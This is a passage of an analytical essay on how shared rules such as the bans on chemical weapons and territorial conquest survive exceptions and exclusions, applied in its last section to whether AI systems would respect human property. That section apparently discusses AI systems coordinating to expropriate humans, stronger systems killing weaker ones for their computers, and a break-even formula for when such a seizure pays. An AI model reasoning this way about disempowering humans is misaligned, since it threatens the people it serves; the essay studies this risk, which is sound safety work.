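Private choices are similar. A lender can refuse anyone who has missed three payments, whatever other lenders do. Hoffman and colleagues modelled a witness's choice whether to accept an offender as a partner, and found that a threshold can be stable. So a party that would not join a fight against a thief might still stop trading with him to protect itself, but only if it thought his theft made him a riskier partner.

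### Exceptions that are yes-or-no facts

If the model is right, an exception does not necessarily weaken a rule. "No gas, except against an enemy who used it first" depends on two yes-or-no facts, and witnesses who can establish both can enforce it. "No gas, unless it would save lives" depends on an estimate, and it would fail for the same reason as the limit of 1,000 deaths. Parties to a convention can therefore accept some exceptions, but they have reason to refuse those that are matters of degree.

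Even clear exceptions have a drawback, because each additional fact gives witnesses another chance to disagree. If a witness gets each fact right 95 percent of the time, and her errors are independent, she will get both of two facts right about 90 percent of the time and all of five facts right about 77 percent.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, contains a large exception of this kind. It bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but exempts a few that already had them. In Article I, the exempt states promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone or help other states make them (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (English text in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR*,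 1969). If it had instead exempted states with an "advanced" weapons programme, governments would have argued about which programmes qualified.

The date is strictly speaking a threshold, but no country was close enough to it to cause a dispute. China, the last of the five states to qualify, had tested its first bomb in 1964, and India, the next country to test one, did so in 1974. The requirement that a state had exploded a device also helped, because a test is much harder to hide than a stored weapon. The date therefore worked almost like a list of five names. Since it had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, no state could rush to get onto the list.

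The exception has not widened since. India, Pakistan and North Korea all later tested nuclear weapons, but none became a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. A definition based on capability would have given each of them an argument for that status.

The model would predict this, but it is not strong evidence for the model. The five exempt states are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council and can block any amendment to the treaty, so the exception might have lasted even with less clear wording. The treaty also relies on inspectors and a negotiated text, which a pure convention lacks. And the definition remained clear but did not stop other countries from building the bomb.

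The five states have kept their advantage for more than half a century, and in the model a bright-line exception would not unravel just because it favours the strong. The same is true of a rule that protected every AI system and no human.

### What the model leaves out

The model shows which rules witnesses could enforce together, but not which rule they will choose. Even with a perfectly clear signal, never punishing is also stable, because a witness who expects the other to ignore a gas attack will ignore it as well. So the parties still need a focal point. The model also has no victim, so we cannot use it to predict whether the witnesses would care as much about protecting one group as another.

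The model also leaves out the offender's choices and treats offences as random. Real offenders can choose acts that witnesses will interpret differently, such as firing white phosphorus and calling it a smokescreen. The model gives both witnesses the same payoffs, but in practice one may be the offender's ally, or strong enough to punish alone. In the draft's extension where punishing a worse offence brings a larger benefit, a single threshold can be an equilibrium, but the payoffs determine where it lies, so the witnesses can't move it to wherever they think best.

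Neither the 2018 draft nor the later preprint is peer-reviewed, and both contain mistakes. The draft's main text swaps two of the payoffs and gets the direction of the slide wrong, although its supplement has both right. For scales with separate levels, the preprint's supplement gives a range of *p* twice as wide as it should be. These mistakes do not affect the central result, which holds because a witness at the threshold is equally likely to see more or less than the other witness. Hoffman and colleagues also took their basic method from established work on "global games", which economists have used to study bank runs and currency attacks.

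Yan, Mathew and Boyd (2023) provide some independent support in *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. In their model, people gain by behaving as others do, and the behaviour can vary continuously. They found that pressure to conform does not hold such a norm in place, and that even weak influences, such as personal preferences or environmental conditions, determine where it ends up. Their model concerns conformity rather than witnesses who have to guess what others saw, so it does not directly confirm the result about punishment. They also conclude, more hopefully, that norms have more room to move towards arrangements that suit people. But if a few strong parties set the norm, it might move towards whatever suits those parties.

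## The rule against taking territory by force, its exceptions and its members

States have weakened the rule against taking territory by force, as parties can weaken any convention, by making exceptions and by excluding groups. Some have claimed that special circumstances justified an exception. In the nineteenth century, the European powers limited conquest among themselves, particularly in their colonies, while conquering peoples they did not count as civilised.

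Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, trace the modern rule to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war as an instrument of national policy. After the Second World War, the victors put a wider ban into the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any State". The Arab League, the Organization of American States and the Organization of African Unity also protected their members' territory in their own charters (Public Seminar, *An Anniversary of Crimea Takeover*, 2015).

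Article 2(4) covers much more than conquest, since a single air strike can break it. Elden (2005), in *Territorial Integrity and the War on Terror*, separates two meanings of "territorial integrity". The first is that states should not seize territory or promote border changes in other states, and the second is that a state is sovereign inside its own borders. The first is the brighter rule because a government that annexes land usually announces it, so other governments do not have to estimate anything.

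### What the counts of conquest show

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argued that states had largely stopped changing borders by force over the previous half century. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, reproduces his counts of territorial wars between states. The last column gives the share of these wars in which territory changed hands.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
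|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Governments kept fighting over territory after 1945. There were 40 territorial conflicts in the next 55 years, slightly more per year than the 18 in the earlier 28-year period. But territory changed hands far less often when they fought.

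Even so, 12 redistributions in 55 years is about one every four and a half years, compared with one every five in the nineteenth century. The rate has fallen only relative to the number of states, which grew greatly as colonies became independent. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, likewise finds that the decline after 1945 is clearest when he divides forcible border changes by the number of neighbouring pairs of states.

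Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, studied attempts to take territory, including small seizures that never led to war. He found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. His data begin in 1918 and now cover 175 attempts up to 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*.

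The method of conquest had changed too. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Today they more often seize a small area first and hope to avoid a war, a strategy called the fait accompli. Altman found that challengers increasingly picked places with few inhabitants or no garrison. In 1999, for example, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian soldiers had left empty for the winter, and India fought to get them back. Argentina had also wrongly hoped to avoid a war in 1982, when it seized the Falkland Islands, which had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants and a small detachment of British marines.

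How much conquest has declined depends on how much weight small places get. The Economist, using Altman's data, reports that violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year to almost none, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas. That is a large gain for the people who might otherwise have changed rulers, but it is weaker evidence of an absolute rule, since a rule against taking any territory should protect an empty island as well as a city.

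Altman concludes that states are restrained by the risk of war rather than by an objection to moving borders. They may in effect be following a threshold rule against taking so much that the victim will fight. Hoffman and colleagues' model of shared punishment predicts that such a threshold will slide, yet small seizures have continued for decades without large ones becoming common again. The victim's own response may explain this. Britain wanted the Falklands back and was prepared to fight for them alone, so it did not need to know whether other governments thought the seizure serious enough to punish. But this offers little protection to a victim that cannot fight.

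Other governments usually face an easier choice, whether to recognise the new border. They care what the rest will do, but the question has a yes-or-no answer that does not depend on how much land changed hands. The United States refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The refusal did not free them, but it let the United States treat them in 1991 as existing states that had regained their independence, with no earlier concession to withdraw.

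The decline of large conquests may have other causes. Schultz notes that modern economies depend less on land, that war has become more destructive, and that trade gives states access to resources they do not own. Settled borders also reinforce themselves, because police, tax collectors and traders on both sides come to rely on them. Neighbours can therefore keep a border out of habit and convenience, regardless of the Charter's rule against conquest. Schultz estimates that in 2025, 80 percent of pairs of neighbouring states had either never had a territorial dispute or had resolved their latest one at least 20 years earlier. Twenty-four pairs had active disputes that had involved military force or threats within the past two decades.

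### How governments stretched self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Governments have argued over what counts as an attack, how soon a state may respond, who the attacker must be and whom a state may defend, even though the exception seems to depend on facts they can check.

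In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that supplying weapons to rebels does not qualify. This kept small incidents from becoming excuses for war, but it also made the self-defence exception a matter of degree. A government considering whether to support a neighbour's claim of self-defence now has to judge how serious a border clash was.

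The timing of self-defence raised a similar problem. After British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada, the U.S. secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that self-defence required an immediate and overwhelming need that left no time for deliberation. Israel stretched this standard considerably in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it said would eventually produce weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a right to act against threats even if it did not know when or where the enemy would strike. Claims about a possible future attack are harder for others to verify than an attack in progress, because they depend on intelligence that others may not have or believe.

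Al-Qaeda, a terrorist group rather than a state, carried out the September 2001 attacks on the United States. The Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence, and the United States invaded Afghanistan, whose government had sheltered the group. By 2014 the United States was bombing the Islamic State group inside Syria without Syria's consent, arguing that Syria was unable or unwilling to stop the group's attacks on Iraq. How hard a government must try to avoid being counted as unwilling is again a matter of degree.

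None of these extensions gave the attacker a right to keep land. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, points out that American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but did not change their borders. Elden had already observed in 2005 that sovereignty inside borders was under pressure, while governments continued to stress that borders should not change. A rule can evidently weaken on one side of a bright line without weakening on the other.

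This harmed states that the rule did not protect. Goettlich argues that the United States made its conquest of Iraq look more legitimate by distinguishing annexation from other kinds of invasion, although international law gives no clear support for treating annexation as worse. He also cites Fazal's argument that the ban on conquest encouraged powerful states to replace other states' governments instead.

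Russia used the exception to take territory. On 21 February 2022 it recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk, as independent states. Three days later it invaded, citing Article 51 and its new treaties with them. In September it declared that it had annexed both, along with two more Ukrainian regions. Article 51 allows a state to defend other states, but Russia was relying on its own recognition of the two regions as states. An exception for defending members is unclear unless there is a clear test of who is a member.

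### Kosovo, Crimea and a case that was supposed to be unique

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without Security Council authorisation to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking the Albanian majority in Kosovo, then a Serbian province. The UN then began administering the province, and in February 2008 Kosovo's parliament declared independence. Condoleezza Rice, the U.S. secretary of state, called Kosovo a special case because of Yugoslavia's break-up, the ethnic cleansing and the long period of UN administration. She said no other place combined all three, so nobody could treat Kosovo as a precedent.

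The states that recognised Kosovo were trying to make an exception for it alone. Serbia and Russia had never agreed to that exception, whereas members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed to the text that defined its five nuclear-weapon states. The circumstances Rice cited could also occur elsewhere, to a greater or lesser extent, so a government could accept her reasoning and still disagree about how much persecution would justify another secession.

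Russia began citing the case within months. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, it recognised two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. President Dmitry Medvedev argued that nobody could tell their inhabitants that independence was acceptable for Kosovo's Albanians but not for them.

The comparison with Kosovo came up again when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russian troops took control of the peninsula in late February, and on 11 March Crimea's parliament adopted a declaration of independence that mentioned Kosovo. The declaration also relied on a 2010 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that Kosovo's declaration did not violate international law. The court had not decided whether Kosovo had a right to secede. A week later, after a hurried referendum, President Vladimir Putin annexed Crimea and told Western governments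 that they had created the Kosovo precedent themselves.

An article from CIRSD, a think tank whose founder was Serbia's foreign minister in 2008, calls the broader argument "remedial secession", a right to leave a state as a remedy for mistreatment. It contends that the United States promoted this right and that Russia then adopted it to justify border changes in the former Soviet Union. But Kosovo became a separate state, and none of the NATO members that had bombed Serbia annexed any of it. Crimea's supposed independence lasted about a day before Russia annexed it. Later that month, the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, for a resolution declaring that the referendum had no validity.

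### The Golan Heights and the terms for Ukraine

Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and extended Israeli law to the area in 1981. The Security Council, with American support, unanimously declared the extension void. In March 2019 President Donald Trump recognised Israeli sovereignty there. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said afterwards that the decision proved a country could keep land it had occupied in a defensive war.

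That would be a much larger exception than Article 51. Self-defence would justify keeping territory as well as fighting for it, and every conqueror would have a reason to say the other side started the war. Even this case was debatable, because Israel had opened the 1967 war with an air strike on Egypt, which it described as self-defence.

Britain, France and Germany refused to follow the American decision on the Golan. The United States got more support after it recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in December 2020. Israel did the same in 2023, and France endorsed Morocco's claim in 2024. Western Sahara had never been a UN member, so governments could accept Morocco's claim without agreeing that one member may take another's land. This fits a pattern that Schultz takes from Altman's work, in which recent conquests have more often involved places whose sovereignty was already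 unclear.

Ukraine's borders were clear, and Russia had accepted them in the 1990s. The territorial terms under discussion have therefore depended on the difference between control and legal title. Under a draft American peace plan that became public in November 2025, the United States and others would have treated Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice (de facto). The plan would also have frozen the front line in the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. By then, Ukraine and its European supporters had largely stopped expecting to retake all the lost land soon, but they refused to recognise it as legally Russian.

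Their refusal looks like a retreat from "no conquest" to "no recognition of conquest", a second defensible line of the kind Schelling described. The Baltic case shows that such a line can hold for a long time. Goettlich thinks wide recognition of Russia's conquests would be the clearest sign that the absolute ban had eroded, and he does not think a deal that gave up land would automatically lead to such recognition.

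Legal scholars Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi argued in 2022 that Russia's claims had no limiting principle and could justify force wherever people resent the borders they inherited. Goettlich disagrees, because Russia appeals to self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own government, and could hardly use that argument to invade Mongolia, where few Russians live. But he accepts that Russia's argument could apply to far more cases than the one India made when it took Goa from Portugal in 1961. Many governments tolerated that conquest as an end to colonial rule, and few such enclaves were left for anyone else to take.

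Legal scholars also worry about who will enforce the ban. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* attributes the ban's past success to American security commitments, and says that Trump's threats against Canada and Denmark put those commitments at risk. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi likewise sees a danger to the whole system if states stop believing that the United States would protect existing borders. That danger would exist even if nobody had ever claimed an exception, because a ban that every government understands still fails if its strongest enforcer loses interest in enforcing it.

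### Did one exception lead to the next?

Russian leaders cited Kosovo's independence as a precedent for Crimea, though they still refused to recognise it. They might have taken Crimea even if Kosovo had remained part of Serbia. Putin later said that he gave the order to start work on "returning" Crimea at the end of an all-night meeting on 22–23 February 2014, just after Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, had fled Kyiv. Russia also had a large naval base in Crimea. Yanukovych's fall and the base were sufficient motives without Kosovo.

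Kosovo may have mattered less directly, by making Russia's leaders expect a weaker response. Records of their discussions might show whether they expected one. It would also help to know whether any of the 58 states that abstained in the General Assembly would have condemned the annexation if not for Kosovo. The public speeches cannot settle this, because a government that has already decided to act will look for the most embarrassing precedent it can find. Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* observes that hardly anyone openly defends annexation after conquest, so conquerors have good reason to look for an exception.

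A survey experiment by Deniz Aksoy, Ted Enamorado and Tony Zirui Yang comes closer to showing cause and effect. Schultz reports that Chinese participants prompted to think about Russia's invasion of Ukraine were more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified. This is evidence that one violation can change opinions about another. It is weaker evidence about what a government will do, particularly since Altman traces many territorial grabs to domestic politics, national image and the ambitions of military officers.

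In nineteenth-century Europe, nationalists argued that political borders should match nations, which gave governments a widely accepted excuse for wars of unification. Nobody applied this idea to borders between colonies. Goettlich finds that European states fought repeatedly in Europe between 1815 and 1914 but never conquered territory from each other's formally established colonies. The political scientist Kalevi Holsti counted 18 wars between European parties in that period, none of them over colonial competition. He counted 29 in the previous century, four of them colonial.

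This is what one would expect if a ready-made exception weakened the limit on conquest. But nationalism also gave Europeans more reason to want each other's land, and they may have cared less about distant frontiers. Goettlich replies that Europeans had often fought over colonies in the eighteenth century. He also concedes that peace in Europe between the main colonial rivals was a necessary condition. The comparison makes it plausible that exceptions matter, but it doesn't show how much.

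### Civilised states and everyone else

The powers that left each other's colonies alone did not show the same restraint toward the people who lived there. James Lorimer, a Scottish jurist, set out the theory in 1883, dividing humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples. He argued that civilised states deserved full political recognition and barbarous ones partial political recognition. He put Turkey, Persia, China, Siam and Japan among the barbarous. Those he called savage were owed only what he called natural or human recognition. John Stuart Mill had gone further, denying that any treatment of a "barbarous" people could violate the law of nations.

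Two rules could apply to the same piece of land, depending on whose claim was at issue. In 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile in Sudan, shortly before a much larger force under British command. Britain claimed the region partly by right of conquest, because it had just defeated the Mahdist state that ruled much of Sudan. It made no such claim against France. Each government argued at length that it had not trespassed on the other's territory, and the two commanders discussed their positions politely. France withdrew, mainly because it was not ready to fight. The Sudanese had lost their state because conquest counted as a valid title against them.

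Fear of retaliation does not fully explain who received protection. Belgium was weak, yet the larger powers respected its colonies. The Ottoman Empire was an old military power, and in 1856 the great powers formally committed to its territorial integrity, but they kept taking its provinces. Italy seized Tripolitania, in modern Libya, in 1911. Goettlich attributes the difference largely to the Ottomans' Muslim identity, which kept Europeans from accepting the empire as civilised, whatever reforms it made.

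"Civilised" was a vague word, but it was fairly easy to tell which countries counted. Those already in the group included the countries they treated as equals, rather than scoring each one on its courts and schools. A membership rule can therefore last a long time even if nobody can define the quality it is supposed to measure, as long as the members agree on who belongs. The vagueness mattered most to countries outside the group, which could not be sure what would get them in. Japan reformed its laws along European lines and in 1894 persuaded Britain to give up its special courts for British subjects there. By then Japan was also building a modern army and navy, which it used to defeat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

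The founders of the League of Nations still made independence depend on a people's supposed ability to govern itself. Article 10 of the League's Covenant, adopted in 1919, protected the territory of all members. Article 22 placed former German and Ottoman territories whose peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves" under the guidance of "advanced nations". It sorted these territories, called mandates, into three classes, largely by their supposed stage of development. The states that ran the mandates strongly influenced when a territory was judged ready to leave the system, and the victors kept their own colonies out of it. Fazal adds that Woodrow Wilson, the League's chief advocate, supported independence for the Poles but not for Egyptians or Indians, and that the United States had already finished its own conquests, including the seizure of Native American land.

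Even formal membership did not fully replace the older test. Ethiopia joined the League in 1923, but when Italy invaded in 1935, it argued that Ethiopia still practised slavery and had never been fit to belong. The League rejected this excuse and imposed sanctions, but the members with the power to protect Ethiopia chose not to. The sanctions left out oil, and the League lifted them after Italy had won. By the end of 1938, Britain and France had both recognised the conquest.

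### From ability to recognised status

The UN General Assembly rejected the test of ability on 14 December 1960. Resolution 1514 declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine states voted for it and none against. The nine that abstained included Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States.

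In *Quasi-States* (1990), the political scientist Robert Jackson described what followed. He distinguished positive sovereignty, a government's ability to run its country and provide for its people, from negative sovereignty, the legal right to be free from outside interference. In his account, states had once generally needed positive sovereignty to obtain negative sovereignty. After decolonisation, a former colony received negative sovereignty because other states recognised it, even if its government could barely function. Jackson called such countries quasi-states. Their neighbours could often have overrun them, but the society of states treated their borders as valid.

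States applied the new test to the Congo almost at once. The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960, and its army mutinied within a week. Katanga, its richest province, declared independence shortly afterwards with Belgian support, copper revenues and its own troops. Katanga had a respectable case on a test of ability, but no state formally recognised it. The UN admitted the Congo in September, and UN forces ended the secession in 1963. Somalia later kept its UN seat through years without a working central government. Somaliland broke away from it in 1991 and governed itself, but no UN member recognised it for more than three decades.

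Status gave states a much clearer test. Governments could argue for years over whether the Congo was ready, but they could easily check whether it was a UN member. Boundaries were equally simple because states recognised former colonies within their existing administrative borders. As CIRSD points out, this is why they denied the Igbo of Biafra a right to independence from Nigeria. In 1964 the Organization of African Unity pledged to respect the borders its members had inherited. African leaders knew that many ethnic groups straddled these borders and that redrawing one would encourage demands to redraw others. The UN Watercourses Convention's *Territorial integrity* notes that the commission advising on Yugoslavia's break-up in the 1990s also gave stable frontiers priority over self-determination.

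But simplicity explains this choice of borders better than it explains why the colonies became independent. "No conquest of European states or their colonies" was also a simple rule, and Europeans had kept their half of it for a century. The people it excluded forced the change. Indonesians fought the Dutch from 1945 to 1949, the Vietnamese defeated France in 1954, and by 1960 the French army had spent six years fighting to keep Algeria. India had won independence after decades of mass protest. Empire had become expensive for countries that the Second World War had left short of money, and voters at home wanted to spend what remained on other things.

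The newly independent states then used their votes in the UN, which had grown from 51 founding members to 99 by the end of 1960, with 17 joining that year alone. Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored Resolution 1514. Each new member was likely to support admitting the next, so membership grew cumulatively, just as it can shrink cumulatively when members exclude the weakest.

The great powers helped, though not always out of sympathy for the colonies. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed a declaration against colonialism in 1960, which embarrassed Western governments in front of countries whose support both sides wanted. The United States had no large empire to defend, but it had European allies that did, and President Eisenhower ordered the American delegation to abstain after an appeal from the British prime minister. Goettlich traces the universal ban on conquest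 partly to an earlier American policy, the Stimson Doctrine of 1932, under which the United States refused to recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria. Its original purpose was to enforce the Open Door, a policy meant to keep China accessible to foreign trade.

The sequence suggests that pressure and interest widened the rule's membership, while simplicity determined where the new line settled and helped keep it there. If the excluded peoples had been unable to fight, protest or vote, there is little reason to think that the difficulty of defining "civilised" would have freed them. Once the rule covered them, the clarity of recognised status protected even governments that could not have defended themselves. It also disadvantaged groups such as the Igbo and the Sahrawis of Western Sahara, who had no recognised state when the list took shape and could not get one by showing that they could govern.

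## What excluding one group would cost the others

Colonised peoples won protection from conquest partly by making empire expensive. Humans might be unable to impose that expense on much stronger AI systems, but they could still be safe if the AI systems had their own reasons to leave humans alone. Several writers have argued that AI systems would have such reasons, because robbing one group would make every remaining owner's property less secure.

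### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson published an early version of this argument in *Prefer law to values* (2009), a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, which he thought was the wrong thing to worry about. He argued that people who had to emigrate would look for a country that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft in check, rather than compare citizens' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Retired emigrants would care less about whether the country valued their skills, but just as much about theft. Humans among vastly more capable robots would resemble these retirees, because they would have little work to offer and would live off what they owned.

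Hanson said humans could prosper for a long time if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans. He did not explain why the robots would keep one law instead of two. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he repeated advice he had given in April 2010 in response to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. He advised making the distinction between "them" and "us" less noticeable and having both sides rely on the same or similar peacekeeping institutions. Following this advice might help bring about a shared law, but the advice is not a reason to expect one.

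Guive's reason is the fear of being robbed next. He adds that even an AI system that nobody robbed would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. He therefore wants to give AI systems property, so that they have something to lose. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib had made a similar proposal in "AI Rights for Human Safety", but they assumed that AI systems would want to hire humans. Guive's argument is meant to hold even if human labour is worth nothing.

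### Why nobody robs Alaska

Guive estimates that Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could seize it by amending the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property and wreck the economy.

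The example is weaker than it looks. Divided among some 340 million other Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each, which is a small gain compared with the harm of a civil war. Daniel Filan raised two more doubts when he interviewed Guive Assadi in episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, released in February 2026. First, Alaskans own guns and would put up some fight. Second, an ordinary American is in much the same position as an Alaskan, whereas an AI system might see little resemblance between itself and a human.

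Compassion makes the example hard to interpret too. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that although nobody robs the elderly or the left-handed, most people would not want to anyway. People whom others would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead, would be a more informative example. The post suggests that even they usually do much better than they would without law, though it offers this as an impression, not a research finding.

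Guive argues that secure property does not depend on instinct. Many hunter-gatherers make a successful hunter share his kill, and they may ridicule, shun or even murder him if he refuses. Modern property rights must therefore rest on something else, which he thinks is the need to coordinate. If so, AI systems without human instincts could also respect property, though we still would not know whose property they would respect.

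Alaska also differs from humans because there are 49 other states like it. If the other states stripped one state of its rights, the people of Wyoming could easily see how the same could happen to them. If AI systems robbed humans, there would be no second group of humans they could rob in the same way.

### Agreeing on a victim

Enough AI systems would have to agree to rob humans before they could do it. *Might law save us* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever a smaller group tries to dominate someone. Anyone who wants to break that commitment has to recruit a majority, measured by power, before the others find out. Each potential recruit has a reason to report the plan, since the others might punish even those who kept quiet about it. The plan also becomes more likely to leak as the number of recruits grows.

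How hard it is to agree on excluding a group depends on how many parties hold power and how clearly society divides. If three AI systems hold more power than everyone else combined, they need only agree among themselves, whereas millions of systems could hardly plot in secret. If every AI system already expects the others to side against humans, one can start openly and count on support without recruiting anyone. Agreement could therefore be hard to reach when it is unclear who the victims would be, but take almost no effort when a bright line already separates them from everyone else.

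### What Russia lost under War Communism

Guive's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Soviet government's policy from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned produce from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. Guive said in the interview that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their population.

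Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimate that national income fell by more than three-fifths between 1913 and 1921, measured within the same borders. Food output per person fell by more than half. Agriculture made up about 44 percent of the economy in 1913, so the rest must have shrunk by roughly 70 percent, which makes Guive's figure for industry plausible. His figure for wages may understate the fall. Markevich and Harrison report that money wages fell to about 4 percent of their prewar value, although workers also lived on barter and existing stocks.

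It is much harder to tell how much of this was due to expropriation. National income was already nearly a fifth below its 1913 level in 1917, the year the Bolsheviks took power. It fell by more than half between 1917 and 1921, but Russia was also fighting a civil war. Markevich and Harrison count 13 million premature deaths from 1914 to 1923, only one in eight of them on the battlefields of the First World War. Most of the others came from famine, disease and civil war fighting.

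Trade had also begun to break down before the Bolsheviks abolished anyone's property rights. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, explain that factories turned to war production, which made consumer goods scarce and expensive. Peasants then sold much less grain, and smaller harvests explain only part of the drop. This supports Guive's point that people supply less when there is little to buy, although war caused the shortage of goods in this case.

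War Communism is weak evidence of how much output would fall if a single idle group were robbed. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, so the peasants had good reason to grow less. If humans lived entirely off their property, AI systems could take that property without losing any human labour. Output would fall only if the AI systems doing the work feared that their own property would be taken too.

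The Soviet default on foreign debt is a closer parallel, because it harmed a separate group. Russia had borrowed $4.5 billion during the war, nearly all of it from Britain and France, and in 1918 the new government refused to repay. According to Harrison and Markevich, it returned to the international bond market only in 1987, after making a token repayment. The default hurt the Soviet government because foreigners still had money they could refuse to lend, whereas humans who had lost everything would have nothing to withhold.

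### Higher wages and sabotage

Weaker AI systems could make robbing humans expensive without fighting on their behalf. Filan imagined an economy in which the strongest systems make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker systems make up 40 percent, and humans do no work. Guive suggested that if the strongest systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or refuse to work for the same wages.

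Suppose the weaker systems save all their wages and now see a 10 percent chance that someone will confiscate their savings. They would need about 11 percent more pay to be as well off on average. If they earn 40 percent of all wages, that would add about 4 percent to the total wage bill for as long as the fear lasted. Each system could ask for higher pay on its own, without organising. A strike would be harder, since each would prefer the others to strike while it went on earning.

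Filan replied that the strongest systems could kill the weaker ones and use their computers to run more copies of themselves. AI systems might therefore find conquest more tempting than Americans who conquered Alaska, who could not fill it with copies of themselves. Guive answered that computers are easier to destroy than land. If weaker systems saw an attack coming, they could blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. An economy might always need small, cheap systems for repetitive work, and the attackers would then have to replace the ones they killed. The two agreed that nobody yet knows how hard valuable computers will be to destroy.

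Humans could do some damage too. Guive pointed out that insurgents often hurt much stronger opponents. Richer AI systems would also have more property that humans could damage, unless the systems' security improved as well. But Guive did not rely on this, since he claims in his essay that property can be safe whatever the balance of hard power, so its owners should not need to be able to defend it.

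### How much risk is worth taking?

None of these writers calculates how large the fear of being next would have to be. The following illustration, which is not theirs, leaves out a great deal. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and AI systems take that share and divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already owns. Each system's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If humans own a tenth of everything, a system that had $90 ends up with $100.

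Suppose the seizure also creates a probability *r* that the system will itself be excluded later and lose everything. On average, its wealth is then multiplied by

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *h*)

A risk-neutral system, meaning one that maximizes its average result, gains from robbing humans whenever the added risk, *r*, is below humans' share of all wealth, *h*. The added risk has to be below 10 percent if humans own a tenth of all wealth, and below 1 percent if they own a hundredth.

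Guive expects AI systems to own most property eventually. In this calculation, humans get safer as their share shrinks, because there is less to take from them while each AI system has as much to lose as before. But an AI system's risk of being robbed next may also shrink if robbing a small, idle group seems to be weak evidence of how anyone else will be treated.

Now suppose the seizure also reduces the value of all wealth by a fraction *d*, because owners invest less or the fight destroys property. The system gains only if

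*r* < (*h* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

The table gives the highest risk at which a risk-neutral system would break even.

| Share owned by humans | No general fall | 1% fall | 5% fall | 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 44.4% |
| **10%** | 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | no gain |
| **1%** | 1% | no gain | no gain | no gain |

If the general fall is as large as the human share, an AI system cannot gain from excluding humans, even if it is certain that nobody will ever exclude it. So a 1 percent fall would be enough to protect humans who own 1 percent of all wealth, but it would make almost no difference if they owned half.

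For this argument to work, though, the fall has to last. Markevich and Harrison estimate that by 1928 Russia's national income was almost 10 percent above its 1913 level, although income per person was still about 3 percent lower. The government had allowed private trade again by then, so this does not show that an economy recovers while expropriation continues. But AI systems that robbed humans once and then convinced one another that the expropriation was over might face only a temporary loss.

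The result also depends on who gets the property. If a few systems that own 4 percent of all wealth took the 1 percent that belongs to humans and shared it with nobody, they would be a quarter richer, which would justify up to a 20 percent risk of losing everything. They would also have to escape punishment by the owners of the other 95 percent, who would see them do it.

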